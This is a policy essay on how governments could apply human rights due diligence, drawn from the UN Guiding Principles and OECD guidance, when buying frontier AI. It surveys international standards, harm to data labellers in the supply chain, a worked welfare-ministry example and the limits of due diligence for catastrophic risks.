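# Human rights due diligence as a model for governments buying frontier AI

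## What is human rights due diligence, and how do governments buy frontier AI?

Human rights due diligence is a continuing process in which an organisation looks for harm to people that may arise from its activities or business relationships, tries to prevent it, and answers for what it fails to prevent. Some companies that buy clothing or electronics from factories abroad apply it to their suppliers. Under the proposal, governments would do something similar when they buy frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time). Before signing a contract, a government would ask how the developer (the company that trains the model) looks for harm the model could do and how it addresses that harm. The government would write the important answers into the contract, check them while the contract runs, and keep the option of buying elsewhere. Much of this needs no new regulation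 of the AI industry because the government acts as a customer, although procurement law limits the terms it may set.

Procurement is an attractive way to regulate AI because governments spend so much. Polsky and Doty (2024), in *How Cities Use the Power of Public Procurement for Responsible AI*, put the US federal government's yearly purchases from outside contractors at nearly $700 billion, and they think procurement may be one of government's most effective tools for regulating AI. That figure covers all goods and services, so it doesn't show how much any one AI developer depends on public customers.

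### The UN Guiding Principles

Human rights due diligence comes from the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, 31 principles that the political scientist John Ruggie drafted as a special representative of the UN Secretary-General. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed them in June 2011. They create no new obligations in international law, though some countries have since written parts of them into their own laws.

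The first part is the state's duty to protect people against human rights abuse by others, including companies. A state is not automatically responsible for what a private company does, but it may breach its own obligations if it does not take appropriate steps to prevent, investigate, punish and redress the abuse. The second part is the company's responsibility to respect human rights, which includes due diligence and applies whether or not the local government enforces anything. The third is access to remedy through courts, public complaints bodies or a company's own grievance procedure. All three parts focus on rights-holders, meaning anyone whose human rights may be harmed, whether or not they have signed a contract.

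A government buying AI fits this scheme a little awkwardly. It is a customer, like a clothing retailer, but the Principles assign due diligence to companies and deal with states separately. Three principles of differing strength cover the state's own business dealings. Under Principle 4, states should take "additional steps" over companies they own, control or substantially support, and should require due diligence where appropriate. Under Principle 5, states that contract for services that may affect human rights should exercise "adequate oversight", with independent monitoring. Under Principle 6, which covers ordinary commercial transactions, including procurement, states should only "promote respect" for human rights by the companies they deal with. The commentary mentions contract terms as one way to do this.

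So Principle 6 encourages a government to demand due diligence from an AI developer, but hardly requires it to. Principle 5 arguably applies as well when the vendor's system helps decide who receives a benefit or whom the police stop, since the company is then helping to deliver a public service that affects people's rights. It would be harder to apply to a chatbot that drafts internal memos. *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), by the expert members of the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, goes further, interpreting states' responsibilities to include due diligence on their own purchasing, including of AI. On this reading, an agency should examine how its purchase may affect people and also expect its suppliers to carry out their own due diligence.

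### The six steps

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, set out the process as six steps in its 2018 guidance on responsible business conduct. It has since used the same steps in voluntary guidance for AI companies. They are easiest to follow through the example of a retailer that buys shirts.

The retailer first embeds the policy by publishing a commitment, making senior managers responsible for it, and putting its expectations into supplier contracts. It should also look at its own buying habits, because a purchasing department that cares only about price and speed can make it impossible for a factory to comply.

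Next, the company identifies harm. The OECD recommends a broad review of countries, products and suppliers, then a closer study of the worst areas, looking beyond direct ("tier 1") suppliers where feasible. The Guiding Principles also call for consulting the people who may be harmed. Because no company can deal with everything at once, it then ranks what it finds. For human rights, the main criterion is severity: how grave the harm is, how many people it reaches and how reversible it is. Ordinary risk management, by contrast, can rank a terrible outcome low because it is improbable. Ranked by severity, a fire in a factory with locked exits would come near the top even if it were unlikely in any given year.

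The third step is to stop, prevent or reduce the harm. What this requires depends on how the retailer is involved, which the next part of this section covers. Fourth, the retailer tracks whether its measures work, using both numbers and workers' accounts. A complaints line can reveal problems that a scheduled visit misses. Fifth, it communicates what it has done, with enough information for outsiders to judge whether its response was adequate. Both the UN and the OECD allow for commercial confidentiality here, and a supplier can rely heavily on that allowance, whether to hide problems or to protect trade secrets.

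The last step is to remedy harm that has already happened, which may mean paying compensation, apologizing, giving someone their job back, or guaranteeing that the practice will end. The steps overlap and repeat, and the OECD warns against treating its suggested actions as a checklist.

### Causing, contributing and being directly linked

Suppose the same retailer owns one factory and buys from several others. If workers in its own factory handle dangerous machinery without safety equipment, the retailer causes the harm. If it changes an order at the last minute but refuses to adjust the deadline or price, and an outside factory breaks labour standards to deliver, the retailer contributes to the harm. If a supplier breaches its contract by subcontracting embroidery to children working at home, the retailer is directly linked to the harm, even if it did nothing to cause it, because the embroidery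 is on its shirts. The United Nations human rights office gives very similar examples in its 2012 guide to the Principles.

A company that causes harm must stop the harm and help put it right. One that contributes must end its own contribution, take part in the remedy, and use its leverage over whoever is responsible for the rest. Leverage means the ability to change the conduct of the organisation doing the harm. A company that is only directly linked to the harm owes no remedy under the Principles, though it may choose to offer one. It must still use whatever leverage it has and seek more if it has too little, for instance by joining with other buyers.

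A government agency could be in any of these positions. If officials rely on a model's faulty output and wrongly cut off someone's benefits, the agency has caused the harm, whoever built the model. It might contribute to a harm by pressing a vendor to deliver before testing is finished. If the developer's subcontractors mistreat the people who label its training data, the agency is probably only linked to the harm. The case is harder when a developer releases a dangerous model worldwide and the agency is one of millions of customers. The agency helps pay for the developer's work but may not use the dangerous capability. Under the Principles, the link has to be through the agency's own operations, products or services, and it is debatable how broadly to interpret that requirement.

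### What it is not

Lawyers and bankers used the term "due diligence" long before human rights specialists adopted it. Before a takeover, the buyer's advisers review the target's accounts, contracts, lawsuits and tax position. In *The Concept of ‘Due Diligence’ in the UN Guiding Principles*, Bonnitcha and McCorquodale describe this as a process for managing risk to the business itself, in which a possible legal claim is one more commercial consideration. A buyer that discovers polluted land can negotiate a lower price and go ahead. Under human rights due diligence, a lower price does not resolve the problem, because the relevant risk is to the people living beside the land. If the acquired company caused abuses and nobody else will provide a remedy, the UN human rights office expects the new owner to make one possible.

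Procurement officials already do a lot of the first kind of checking. They ask whether a vendor is solvent, whether it can deliver, and whether the price is fair. An AI vendor could pass all these checks with a model that seriously harms people who aren't party to the contract.

Bonnitcha and McCorquodale also identify a second, legal meaning of due diligence, the standard of care that a person or a state must meet to avoid blame. They argue that the Guiding Principles do not keep the two meanings separate. They propose that a company should be responsible for its own infringements however careful it was, and that the standard of care should matter only for infringements by third parties. Ruggie and Sherman (2017) rejected the criticism in a reply and objected to viewing the regulation of multinational companies through legal ideas made for states. Applied to a government agency, Bonnitcha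 and McCorquodale's reading would mean that even extensive records of vendor checks are no defence when the agency's own use of a model injures someone. The records would help only where the question is what the agency should have done about the developer.

A human rights impact assessment is narrower still. It is a study, usually done at one point in time, of how a project may affect people, and it belongs to the second of the six steps. The UN human rights office considers one assessment insufficient unless the operation and its surroundings stay largely unchanged. It calls for repeat assessments before a new activity or relationship, before major decisions such as a product launch, when outside conditions change, and periodically in any case. An AI vendor may replace the model behind a service several times during one contract, and an assessment of the version first bought then describes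 a product the agency no longer uses.

### The stages of a public purchase

A government agency has several chances to set conditions when it buys AI, and some are better than others. The first is specification, when the agency decides and records what it needs. At this stage it can require evidence from every bidder, such as test results for the intended use or an account of how the developer handles dangerous capabilities. It can also decide not to use an AI model for the task. The UN human rights office stresses early action because the terms set at the start of a relationship often determine how hard it will be to protect people later.

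The agency then selects a supplier. In the usual process that Polsky and Doty describe, it publishes a request for proposals, companies answer by a closing date, and the agency picks a winner. The agency can disqualify bidders that lack a due diligence process, or it can make due diligence part of the scoring. Exclusion, which bars a company from public contracts for a time because of past misconduct, also applies at this stage. All of these measures depend on information, which vendors may withhold. Polsky and Doty describe an agency shopping for AI translation software whose prospective vendor refused to share its accuracy figure, calling it proprietary, even though the agency had to compare rival bids. An agency with several acceptable bids can reject such a vendor. It doesn't have that option in a "sole-source" purchase, where only one supplier can provide what it wants, and the UN Working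 Group on Business and Human Rights notes that only a few large companies design and develop AI.

When the two sides sign the contract at award, the vendor's promises become terms that the agency can enforce. These might include a right to audit, a duty to report serious incidents, notice before the vendor changes the model, and flow-down terms, which the main contractor must pass on to its subcontractors. Conditions that officials discussed during selection but left out of the contract are of very little use afterwards.

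Due diligence has to become continuous during performance, the stage when the agency is using the system. The agency can ask for regular reports, repeat its tests after an update, take complaints from the public, and tie payment or renewal to the results. At each renewal, it regains some of the bargaining power it lost on signing. But reports and audit rights won't change a vendor's behaviour unless someone reads the reports and carries out the audits.

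A government can leave a supplier by letting the contract expire, choosing not to renew it, or terminating it early. Under the Guiding Principles, a buyer should consider ending a relationship when it lacks leverage and cannot get more, after weighing the harm that leaving might do. A relationship is "crucial" if it supplies something essential for which no reasonable alternative exists. A buyer may stay in a crucial relationship for a time, but the more severe the abuse, the sooner it must see change, and meanwhile it must be able to show its own continuing efforts to address the abuse. An agency whose benefit payments run through one company's model could easily be in such a relationship. When the contract is awarded, it must already include the terms that make leaving possible, such as the return of data in a usable form and help with moving to another supplier.

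### From developer to agency

The vendor, the company that signs the contract with the government, is often not the model's developer. OpenAI's models reach many customers through Microsoft's cloud service, and Anthropic's through Amazon's and Google's. A reseller may also stand between the cloud provider and the agency. The agency may buy this way because it already holds a framework contract with the reseller, or because its security officials have already approved the cloud. A model can also be built into another product, such as a case-management program whose maker rents the model from a cloud provider. The officials who buy the program may not know which model it contains.

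The developer has a contract with the cloud provider, the cloud provider with the reseller, and the reseller with the agency. A contract generally gives rights and duties only to its parties, so the agency usually cannot demand safety records from the developer or sue it for skipping a test. The agency can make demands of the reseller, but the reseller had no part in training the model and can do little more than pass on the developer's published documents. A flow-down term might solve this if every company in the chain accepts it. The cloud provider may well refuse, arguing that the model is a standard commercial product offered to everyone on the same terms.

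Under the Guiding Principles, due diligence can extend to companies with which the buyer has no contract. In *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2011), an advance version of its guide, the UN human rights office says due diligence must cover indirect relationships "beyond the first tier". For supply chains too long to inspect in full, the OECD suggests identifying "control points", intermediary companies that handle much of the trade, and checking how well they examine their own suppliers. The large cloud providers seem like natural control points, but they have a financial interest in the developers, since Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google in Anthropic. An agency that cancels its reseller's contract over a developer's conduct may also still be using the same model in a product bought from another vendor.

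## What do international standards ask of a government that buys AI?

The Guiding Principles date from 2011, long before governments could buy a frontier model. Since 2024 the United Nations, the OECD and the Council of Europe have all published standards on AI and human rights. These broadly agree that someone should look for possible harm before and during a system's use, and give people a way to complain. They differ in legal force and in how early in the developer's work they apply. The fullest guidance on what a company should do while it builds and tests a model is voluntary, and the one new treaty does not cover national defence.

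### The UN Working Group on buying AI

For its 2025 report, the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights collected more than 75 written submissions from states, companies, civil society groups and academics. It also interviewed experts and held consultations, some open to anyone and some for particular regions or groups such as trade unions. Much of this is testimony from people who chose to answer a public call, so it is good evidence of what can go wrong when a government buys AI but does not reliably show how often problems occur.

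The experts hold that a government owes due diligence on its own purchases, so they recommend that it require clear documentation of what a system can do, where it fails and where its data came from. They also recommend that it arrange independent oversight, enter the system in a public register, and notify people when the system affects their rights. The Working Group wants the burden of proof to shift to public authorities and businesses. If a benefits agency used a model to summarise claimants' files, and a claimant said the summary left out a doctor's letter, the agency might have to show that the omission did no harm. The Working Group also wants some uses banned, including mass surveillance, predictive policing and social scoring.

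Market concentration and secrecy make these jobs hard. Because so few companies develop AI, a buyer has little choice and can become locked in to one vendor, though the Working Group thinks open-source models are starting to help. Governments that disclose their AI systems tend to disclose the low-risk ones, while defence and intelligence agencies use AI with little or no transparency. During negotiations on the European Union's AI Act, lawmakers exempted police and migration authorities from listing their high-risk systems in a public database, even though a ranking by severity would put those systems first. Secrecy also undermines remedy, because people can't contest the use of a system they don't know about.

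Officials who buy AI know less than the vendor about how the product works, and according to the Working Group they have little time to question what the vendor tells them. Many also know little human rights law. The procurement scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells concludes in *UN WG on business and human rights' report on AI procurement* that a state without enough capacity cannot effectively regulate the AI that its public sector buys and uses. That seems right, because almost every recommendation depends on somebody in the agency having the time to read the vendor's documents and the ability to understand them.

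A Danish case shows what can happen when a government checks a technology's risks only after buying it. The municipality of Helsingør had bought Chromebooks and Google's Workspace software for all its primary schools. In 2022 the Danish data protection authority suspended their use because nobody had dealt with the risk that personal data would pass to Google. The Working Group finds that such late checks are common, and that most analysis of harm from governments' own AI systems has come after the harm occurred.

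The report deals mainly with "narrow AI", meaning systems built for a specific task, and does not directly cover development. Both limits matter a great deal for frontier AI. A fraud-detection tool has one purpose, so an agency can work out in advance who suffers if it flags the wrong person. Staff with a general-purpose model may start by drafting letters and a few months later use it to screen job applications, with no new purchase to prompt a new assessment. Because the report does not directly cover development, it leaves out how the developer trained the model, which dangerous capabilities the developer tested for and how well the developer guards the model against theft. The Working Group says that human rights duties apply at every stage of a system's life, but it doesn't work out what they require at the early stages. The UN human rights office covered companies that design and develop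 AI in a separate report to the same 2025 session of the Human Rights Council. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre describes that report as a study of how to apply the Guiding Principles in practice to technology companies.

The Working Group's advice to private buyers deals most directly with the developer. It suggests that they use procurement to demand a software bill of materials (a list of a product's software components) or documents that help explain a system's results. It says transparency should override trade secrets, especially where the risk to human rights is high. It also observes that many businesses buy from the same few developers and would learn more and have more leverage if they acted together. Government agencies could follow this advice too.

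### Due diligence as a state's legal duty

In July 2025 the UN Human Rights Council adopted the resolution *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* without a vote. It mandated another report from the UN human rights office, this time on states. The office published it on 18 June 2026, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*. The report covers the whole life of an AI system, including its design and training data.

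García Salamanca's *State Obligations in the Digital Age* explains that the office treats due diligence as an obligation states already have under general international law, and only secondarily as a process for companies. This is close to the standard of care that Bonnitcha and McCorquodale described.

The UN office traces the standard to old disputes between states. In the Trail Smelter arbitration, which ended in 1941, a tribunal held Canada responsible for smelter fumes that had damaged farmland across the border in Washington State. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships about mines it must have known were in its waters. The most recent authority is a 2025 advisory opinion on climate change from the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. The office applies to AI the opinion's description of "enhanced"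 due diligence, which includes risk assessment based on the best available science, independent monitoring, transparency and access to remedy.

The argument is stronger for the basic duty than for the enhanced one. A government whose AI system harms its own residents already has obligations to them under human rights treaties, whether or not the analogy with a smelter holds. But the Inter-American Court has authority only in the Americas, its advisory opinions lack the force of a judgment, and this one was about the climate. A European finance ministry buying a chatbot could reasonably argue that the opinion creates no obligation for it.

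Under the basic duty, a state is responsible for dealing with harm it knew or ought to have known about. García Salamanca reports the office's view that the risks of biased results and automation errors are now so well documented that no state can claim to be unaware of them. This could matter for frontier AI because developers usually release each model with a system card, a report on its tests, limits and safeguards. If a system card describes a serious weakness and an agency buys the model anyway, the agency will struggle to argue that the resulting harm was unforeseeable. Leaving the system card unread would not help, because the test includes what the agency ought to have known.

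The office also invokes the precautionary principle. If a state cannot adequately assess or reduce the risks of a system in a sensitive area, it may have to do without the system. The CADE Project's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle* lists policing, border control, migration, welfare and military uses as such areas. García Salamanca reads the principle as requiring the state to show that a system is safe, instead of leaving the people affected to prove harm. Applied strictly, that could rule out a lot of frontier AI, because developers can't fully explain why their models behave as they do. How much it rules out in practice depends on how much uncertainty a government may accept in an adequate assessment.

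The office criticizes a gap in procurement rules. Many countries have general requirements for public authorities to carry out impact assessments, but no binding standards for buying privately developed systems that run public services. An agency could therefore sign a contract before assessing the system's impact. The office recommends independent human rights impact assessments, continued monitoring and contract terms that hold the vendor accountable, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre. It also wants states to remove legal barriers, such as excessive trade-secret claims, that keep people from getting justice.

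The CADE Project reports that the office also wants states to regulate developers, data brokers and infrastructure providers, and to empower supervisory authorities to require independent audits of high-risk systems. A regulator could then require an audit even if the developer has no contract with the government.

García Salamanca points out that the office proposes no binding mechanism for governments that lack the will or the technical skill to assess risks, and ends by recommending that states use its own advisory services. Volker Türk, the head of the office, has since gone further. In September 2026 he called for independent verification and common safety limits, as reported in Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’ as nations vie to shape* (2026).

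### The OECD's guidance for companies

Two OECD committees approved the *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* in January 2026, and the OECD published it in February. An expert group of more than 100 people from governments, companies, unions and civil society worked on it. The guidance is for multinational companies, which it sorts into three overlapping groups. The first supplies what AI development needs, such as labelled data, chips, cloud computing and investment. The second takes part in an AI system's life cycle, from planning and data collection through model building and testing to operation. The third uses AI in any industry, such as banking or manufacturing.

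Companies that develop or use AI should all apply the OECD's six steps to their own work and to their business relationships. A developer should look for possible harm while designing and training a model, and again when testing it. The OECD's practical examples include preparing a response plan before a system goes into use and suspending a system temporarily or permanently. A company that only uses AI should start with its own use. For example, a bank that screens loan applications with a rented model would look for unfair refusals and ask what the model's supplier had done to prevent them.

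The OECD guidance helps government buyers because it covers companies that sell or license AI systems as well as those that build them. A multinational reseller should therefore do its own due diligence and not simply forward the developer's documents. The guidance also covers cloud providers, but most of its examples concern companies that design, develop and deploy AI, and fewer concern suppliers of computing and capital.

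Each of the six steps in the OECD process opens with a guide to related provisions in other AI risk frameworks, so a developer that already follows one of those frameworks can see how much of the process it has completed. According to the OECD, the remaining gaps tend to be in consulting affected people and providing remedy, which the other frameworks cover less fully. An agency comparing bids could start with those two subjects, since a vendor that points to its existing certificates may have done little about either.

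None of this is compulsory. The OECD describes its standards as voluntary and relies partly on companies' self-interest, arguing that a reputation for responsible AI will help them raise money and win customers. It says that business customers increasingly consider AI risk management when they buy. This incentive depends on customers turning down vendors that manage risk badly. Governments that adhere to the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies must also maintain national contact points, offices that hear complaints against companies and try to mediate. These offices cannot order a company to pay compensation or change a product.

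OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups that lobbied for a stronger text, was disappointed with the guidance, mainly because it doesn't list the wide range of harm AI can do to human rights, workers, the environment and competition, or illustrate it with detailed examples. The OECD would presumably reply that companies should identify their own risks and that its examples were never meant to be exhaustive. But a company can only rank the harms it has thought of, and starting with a short list may lead it to stop looking too soon. OECD Watch still considers the guidance useful, mostly because it applies all six steps to AI and emphasises consulting affected people at each one. It expects the OECD to add online examples for particular risks and users.

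It also criticizes the OECD for saying nothing about governments as users of AI, or as possible "mis-users" under repressive regimes. The guidance does discuss deploying AI where local law conflicts with international standards, which covers part of the problem from the company's side. A government that wants advice on its own conduct as a buyer still has to consult the UN documents.

### The Council of Europe's treaty

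The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the European Union. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, which opened for signature on 5 September 2024, is the first binding international treaty on AI. It applies to public authorities and to private companies acting on their behalf, so it would cover both a welfare agency that uses a model and a contractor that runs the model for the agency.

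Countries that join the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks of AI systems, taking account of how severe and likely the harm is. Where appropriate, they must require testing before a system first becomes available and again after significant changes. Retesting after changes would help an agency whose vendor keeps replacing the model, although "where appropriate" gives each government wide discretion over when to require it.

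The treaty is looser for companies that are not acting on the government's behalf. Each country must address the risks these companies create, but it may choose how, and it need not apply the treaty's obligations to them. The Working Group calls this a gap in protection. A developer that sells a standard product through a reseller is probably not acting on the government's behalf, so it would fall under the looser rule. The treaty also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A training run inside a developer's data centre would normally be exempt.

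The security exemptions are broad. Countries need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, though those activities must still respect international law. National defence is outside the treaty altogether. An intelligence agency or an army could therefore buy a frontier model without following any of the treaty's procedures. The Working Group found the least transparency in these same parts of government. The UN human rights office, by contrast, counts military applications among the uses that call for the most caution.

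The treaty has been slow to take effect. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe (Wahl, *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*). The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but the Union is not a member, so its ratification doesn't count towards the three. Albania signed a month later, bringing the number of signatories to 21 by the Council of Europe's count. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists Albania's signature but gives no date on which the treaty takes effect for the European Union. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, signed in September 2024, but a signature alone does not bind a country to a treaty's obligations.

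Alongside the treaty, the Council of Europe's AI committee adopted an impact assessment method called HUDERIA in November 2024. The user first gathers facts about the system's purpose, design and development, and the setting where it will operate, then decides whether a full assessment is worthwhile. Next, the user identifies the people the system may affect and involves them. In the full assessment, the user judges each possible harm by its severity and likelihood. Finally, the user plans how to reduce the harm and provide remedy. The user repeats the process as the system or its surroundings change.

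HUDERIA is optional, and even countries that ratify the treaty can use another method. An agency buying a simple tool could follow most of it without help, but with a frontier model it would get stuck early because the developer holds the information about design and development. The developer might have published some of this, but the agency would have to negotiate for the rest.

### Binding duties and advice

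The standards differ in whom they bind, and none of them gives a buyer a right to inspect a developer.

| Standard | Legal force | Addressed to | Training and testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing human rights treaties | Binding on the states that have joined | States | Indirectly, through the duty to protect people from harm by companies |
| UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, 2025 | Advice | States and companies that buy AI | Not covered directly |
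| UN human rights office, June 2026 | Advice on what binding law requires | States | Covered, mainly through regulation of developers |
| OECD guidance, 2026 | Voluntary | Multinational companies | Covered directly |
| Council of Europe convention | Binding on parties once in force | States | Some testing before release; most earlier research exempt |
| HUDERIA | Optional method | Governments and companies assessing a system | Asks for facts about design and development |

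The binding legal duties fall on states and mostly concern how governments use a system. If an agency uses a model to discriminate against benefit claimants, it violates treaties that its government joined long before the model existed. It is much less clear that the same treaties require the agency to find out, before buying a model, whether the developer tested its ability to help people build weapons. The UN human rights office's reasoning suggests that they do, since a state must address risks it ought to know about, but courts don't have to adopt that reasoning.

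Binding rules for developers come from regulation. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, whether or not they sell to governments. In countries without such a law, an agency that wants assurance about training and testing has to get it by agreement. It could write the OECD's voluntary steps into the contract, which would legally require the vendor to follow them. If the vendor is a reseller, however, the contract would not bind the developer.

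## Does the due diligence method fit the harms of frontier AI?

A government that writes the OECD's six steps into a contract still has to decide whom it wants to protect. Making and running frontier AI can harm the workers who label training data, the miners and factory workers behind the chips, and the people who live near data centres. A government can harm people when it uses a model to make decisions about them. A model can also harm the public at large, for instance by helping someone build a weapon or by acting in ways its developer can't stop. Due diligence suits harms from the supply chain and the government's own decisions fairly well, but it needs a lot of help from other methods to address dangers to the public at large.

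### People in the supply chain

Developers often use outsourcing companies or online platforms to find people to label images, rate a model's answers and write examples for it to copy. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) reports a survey of 57 such workers in Kenya, which the pay-research group ran with the country's Data Labelers Association. In the month before the survey, women earned an average of about 21,850 Kenyan shillings from their main platform or employer, while men earned about 26,100 (around $200). After adjusting for hours, 94% of the women and 72% of the men earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs, although no minimum wage formally covers their work. But only two in ten men, and none of the women, reached WageIndicator's estimate of what a self-employed worker needs to live on after paying for electricity, internet access and insurance. Women did an average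 of 20 hours of unpaid work a month, and six in ten respondents called the work mentally exhausting.

The respondents were volunteers who answered during a wave of layoffs. Meta had just ended its contract with Sama, a Nairobi outsourcing company, and more than 1,000 people had lost their jobs. The timing probably affected respondents' answers about stress and job security more than those about pay. The layoffs also show how much a buyer can hurt workers by leaving a supplier.

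Some of the work is disturbing in itself. Rojas (2025) writes in *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*, a report for the news agency AFP, that people have to sort and annotate thousands of crime-scene photographs before a model can write an autopsy report. Ephantus Kanyugi, a Kenyan labeller, told AFP that workers spent whole days looking at dead bodies without mental health support. Kanyugi is also vice president of the association that helped run the survey, so this account and the survey are not fully independent.

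Workers elsewhere have made similar complaints. SOMO, a Dutch group that investigates multinationals, has collected press reports of several disputes. Workers in the Philippines who labelled data for Google's self-driving car division through Scale AI said they were paid less than the legal minimum and had no health insurance or paid leave. In the United States, the contractor GlobalLogic reportedly fired people working on Google's Gemini models after they raised concerns about pay and conditions. Staff at Covalen in Dublin, whose work for Meta includes AI training, went on strike in January 2026. AWU-CWA, a union of Google workers, and the campaign group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and describe complex webs of contractors there too. These accounts are good evidence that the problem exists in rich and poor countries, but they do not establish how common it is.

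Assessors can check conditions at a labelling company. Fairwork (2025), a research project based at Oxford, assessed one of Appen's sites in the Philippines using a staff survey, 14 long interviews and evidence from management. But Appen reports a workforce of more than a million, including freelancers who work remotely, and an assessor can't visit all of them.

Further up the supply chain, the Manushya Foundation, a campaign group, criticizes the OECD's AI guidance for neglecting the Congolese miners who dig cobalt for AI chips. Johnston (2025), in *Human Rights in the AI Supply Chain*, observes that researchers have studied such harm less than harm from AI's use. Some companies do look for it. Google's *2025 Statement Against Modern Slavery* describes a programme that maps the suppliers behind the company's direct suppliers, including those for its data centre equipment, to find possible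 forced labour. Data centres also do harm through the energy and water they consume. This harm falls disproportionately on communities in poorer countries, according to Amnesty International's *Violations in the Shell* (2026), but those communities are at least easy to find and consult.

Due diligence was made for supply chain problems such as the mistreatment of data labellers. A developer that buys data from a supplier mistreating its labellers is directly linked to the harm, and the OECD warns that the developer may over time become a contributor to it if it keeps buying without acting. A government agency is several contracts further away, so the most useful thing it can ask is whether the developer checks its own suppliers. The OECD suggests that makers of foundation models (large models on which others build products) may be control points in the AI industry, because a few of them do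 business with many other companies.

### A welfare ministry buys a model

Due diligence is easier when the government itself uses the model on people, because it knows who they are and can change its own conduct. Suppose a welfare ministry buys a frontier model through a cloud reseller. The model summarises each claimant's file, suggests whether the claim meets the rules and drafts a letter. A caseworker makes the decision.

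To embed the policy, the ministry puts a senior official in charge and tells caseworkers that they, not the model, decide claims. It also has to review its own targets, because if managers expect each caseworker to close twice as many claims as before, nobody will have time to open the original documents, regardless of the policy. The ministry tells the reseller what it expects and asks for a contact at the developer.

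Next, to identify harms, the agency consults claimants' groups and caseworkers, who know which claims tend to be mishandled. It then runs the model on old claims where an appeal has already settled the right answer, and compares the errors for disabled people, people with irregular work and people who write the language poorly. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (2025) sets out a similar method, based on the Guiding Principles, of choosing tasks where the model could plausibly harm someone's rights, designing ways to measure the risk, and analysing the results across different uses.

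Suppose the ministry handles 200,000 claims a year and the model wrongly suggests refusing 2% of them, or 4,000. If caseworkers catch three-quarters of the mistakes, 1,000 people still lose money they are owed. If they are in a hurry and catch only half, 2,000 do. The ministry would rank these refusals near the top, because someone with no other income may lose their home, and back pay won't return it. Badly worded letters might reach many more people, but the ministry can correct them with a second letter.

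The ministry should also examine companies further up the supply chain. The OECD advises customers to ask which risks a supplier has found, how it ranked them, what it did about them and how it tracks the results. If the reseller can't answer, the OECD suggests using academic studies, civil society reports and outside ratings. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is one such rating.

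The third step is prevention. The ministry would itself cause a wrongful refusal, so it can't leave prevention to the vendor. It could stop the model from suggesting refusals and have it only summarise files and point out missing documents. It could also require caseworkers to read the original evidence before they refuse anyone. Letting the model suggest only approvals would be safer but not harmless, since a ministry that overpays people may later demand the money back. The ministry should also ask for a contract that gives it notice before the model changes and the right to keep the old version until it has tested the new one.

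The ministry could track results by counting how many appeals succeed. But many people never appeal, so it should also have a second caseworker decide a random sample of claims without seeing the model's output. A gap between the two sets of decisions would show the model's influence, including mistakes nobody complained about. The ministry should repeat its test on old claims after every model update.

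Communication starts with the decision letter, in which the ministry should tell claimants that it used a model in their case and how they can challenge the result. The ministry can also publish error rates for different groups. Because these are its own findings, the developer's trade secrets are hardly an obstacle, as long as the contract does not forbid customers from publishing test results.

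The last step is remedy, in which the ministry reopens the wrong decision, pays what it owes, compensates the claimant for harms such as eviction, and apologizes. It should also search for other claimants affected by the same fault, without waiting for them to complain. If it can't fix the fault, it can stop using the system altogether, which the OECD lists as a possible remedy.

The ministry can do most of this work itself. It has much more trouble finding out whether the same model could help a stranger make a biological weapon, and handling benefit claims carefully would not prevent such use.

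### The public at large

A general-purpose model can be dangerous because of what it can do, whatever the customer intends to use it for. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) contrasts such models with systems whose danger comes from a particular use. This danger is still a human rights matter. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues from the right to life, which several human rights treaties protect, that states have an international obligation to regulate AI that could cause a catastrophe. The OECD also lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks among possible high-risk uses. However, several of the six due diligence steps work badly for this kind of harm.

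A retailer can consult the workers in a factory, but an epidemic engineered with the help of AI could harm anyone. The OECD allows companies to consult independent experts when they can't reach affected people directly, and epidemiologists would probably know more about the danger than a random group of citizens. But consultation also gives people some say over the risks that others impose on them, which experts can't provide. An elected government might claim to speak for its own residents, but hardly for people abroad.

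The harm may also begin inside the developer, even before it sells anything, if someone steals the model or an employee misuses it. The OECD tells companies that build AI to consider both possibilities during development. In these cases the developer may be the source of the harm while also judging how serious it is and holding most of the evidence. *Catastrophic Liability* describes developers' safety practices and testing as often highly opaque.

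Leaving the supplier also does less good when the harm comes from a dangerous capability. When the welfare ministry stops using a model on benefit claims, its claimants are safe from the model's mistakes. But if it cancels the contract because of a dangerous capability, the developer still has the model and its other customers, so the claimants remain in as much danger as everyone else unless the cancellation changes what the developer does.

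Most seriously, the OECD describes due diligence as a standard of improvement, not of perfection. That is sensible for wages, which a supplier might raise over several years, but not for a model that can help cause a pandemic, because the developer may not get a second chance and there may be no adequate remedy. The guidance does advise companies to responsibly stop development and deployment when severe harm is occurring or significant harm is imminent, until they can manage the risk. But someone has to recognize that the harm is imminent, and there may be no warning. A developer therefore needs to decide beforehand what would make it stop.

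### Severity and safety thresholds

Several developers have published safety frameworks, which are policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. Typically, the developer sets a capability threshold in advance, such as being able to give substantial help to a novice who wants to make a biological weapon, and then tests its models against it. A result at or near the threshold calls for stronger safeguards or a pause.

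Frontier AI safety frameworks have a lot in common with the severity ranking used in due diligence. Both give priority to the worst outcomes and call for action before anyone is hurt. A biological weapon, a standard subject of safety frameworks, would rank at or near the top on gravity, number of people affected and irreversibility.

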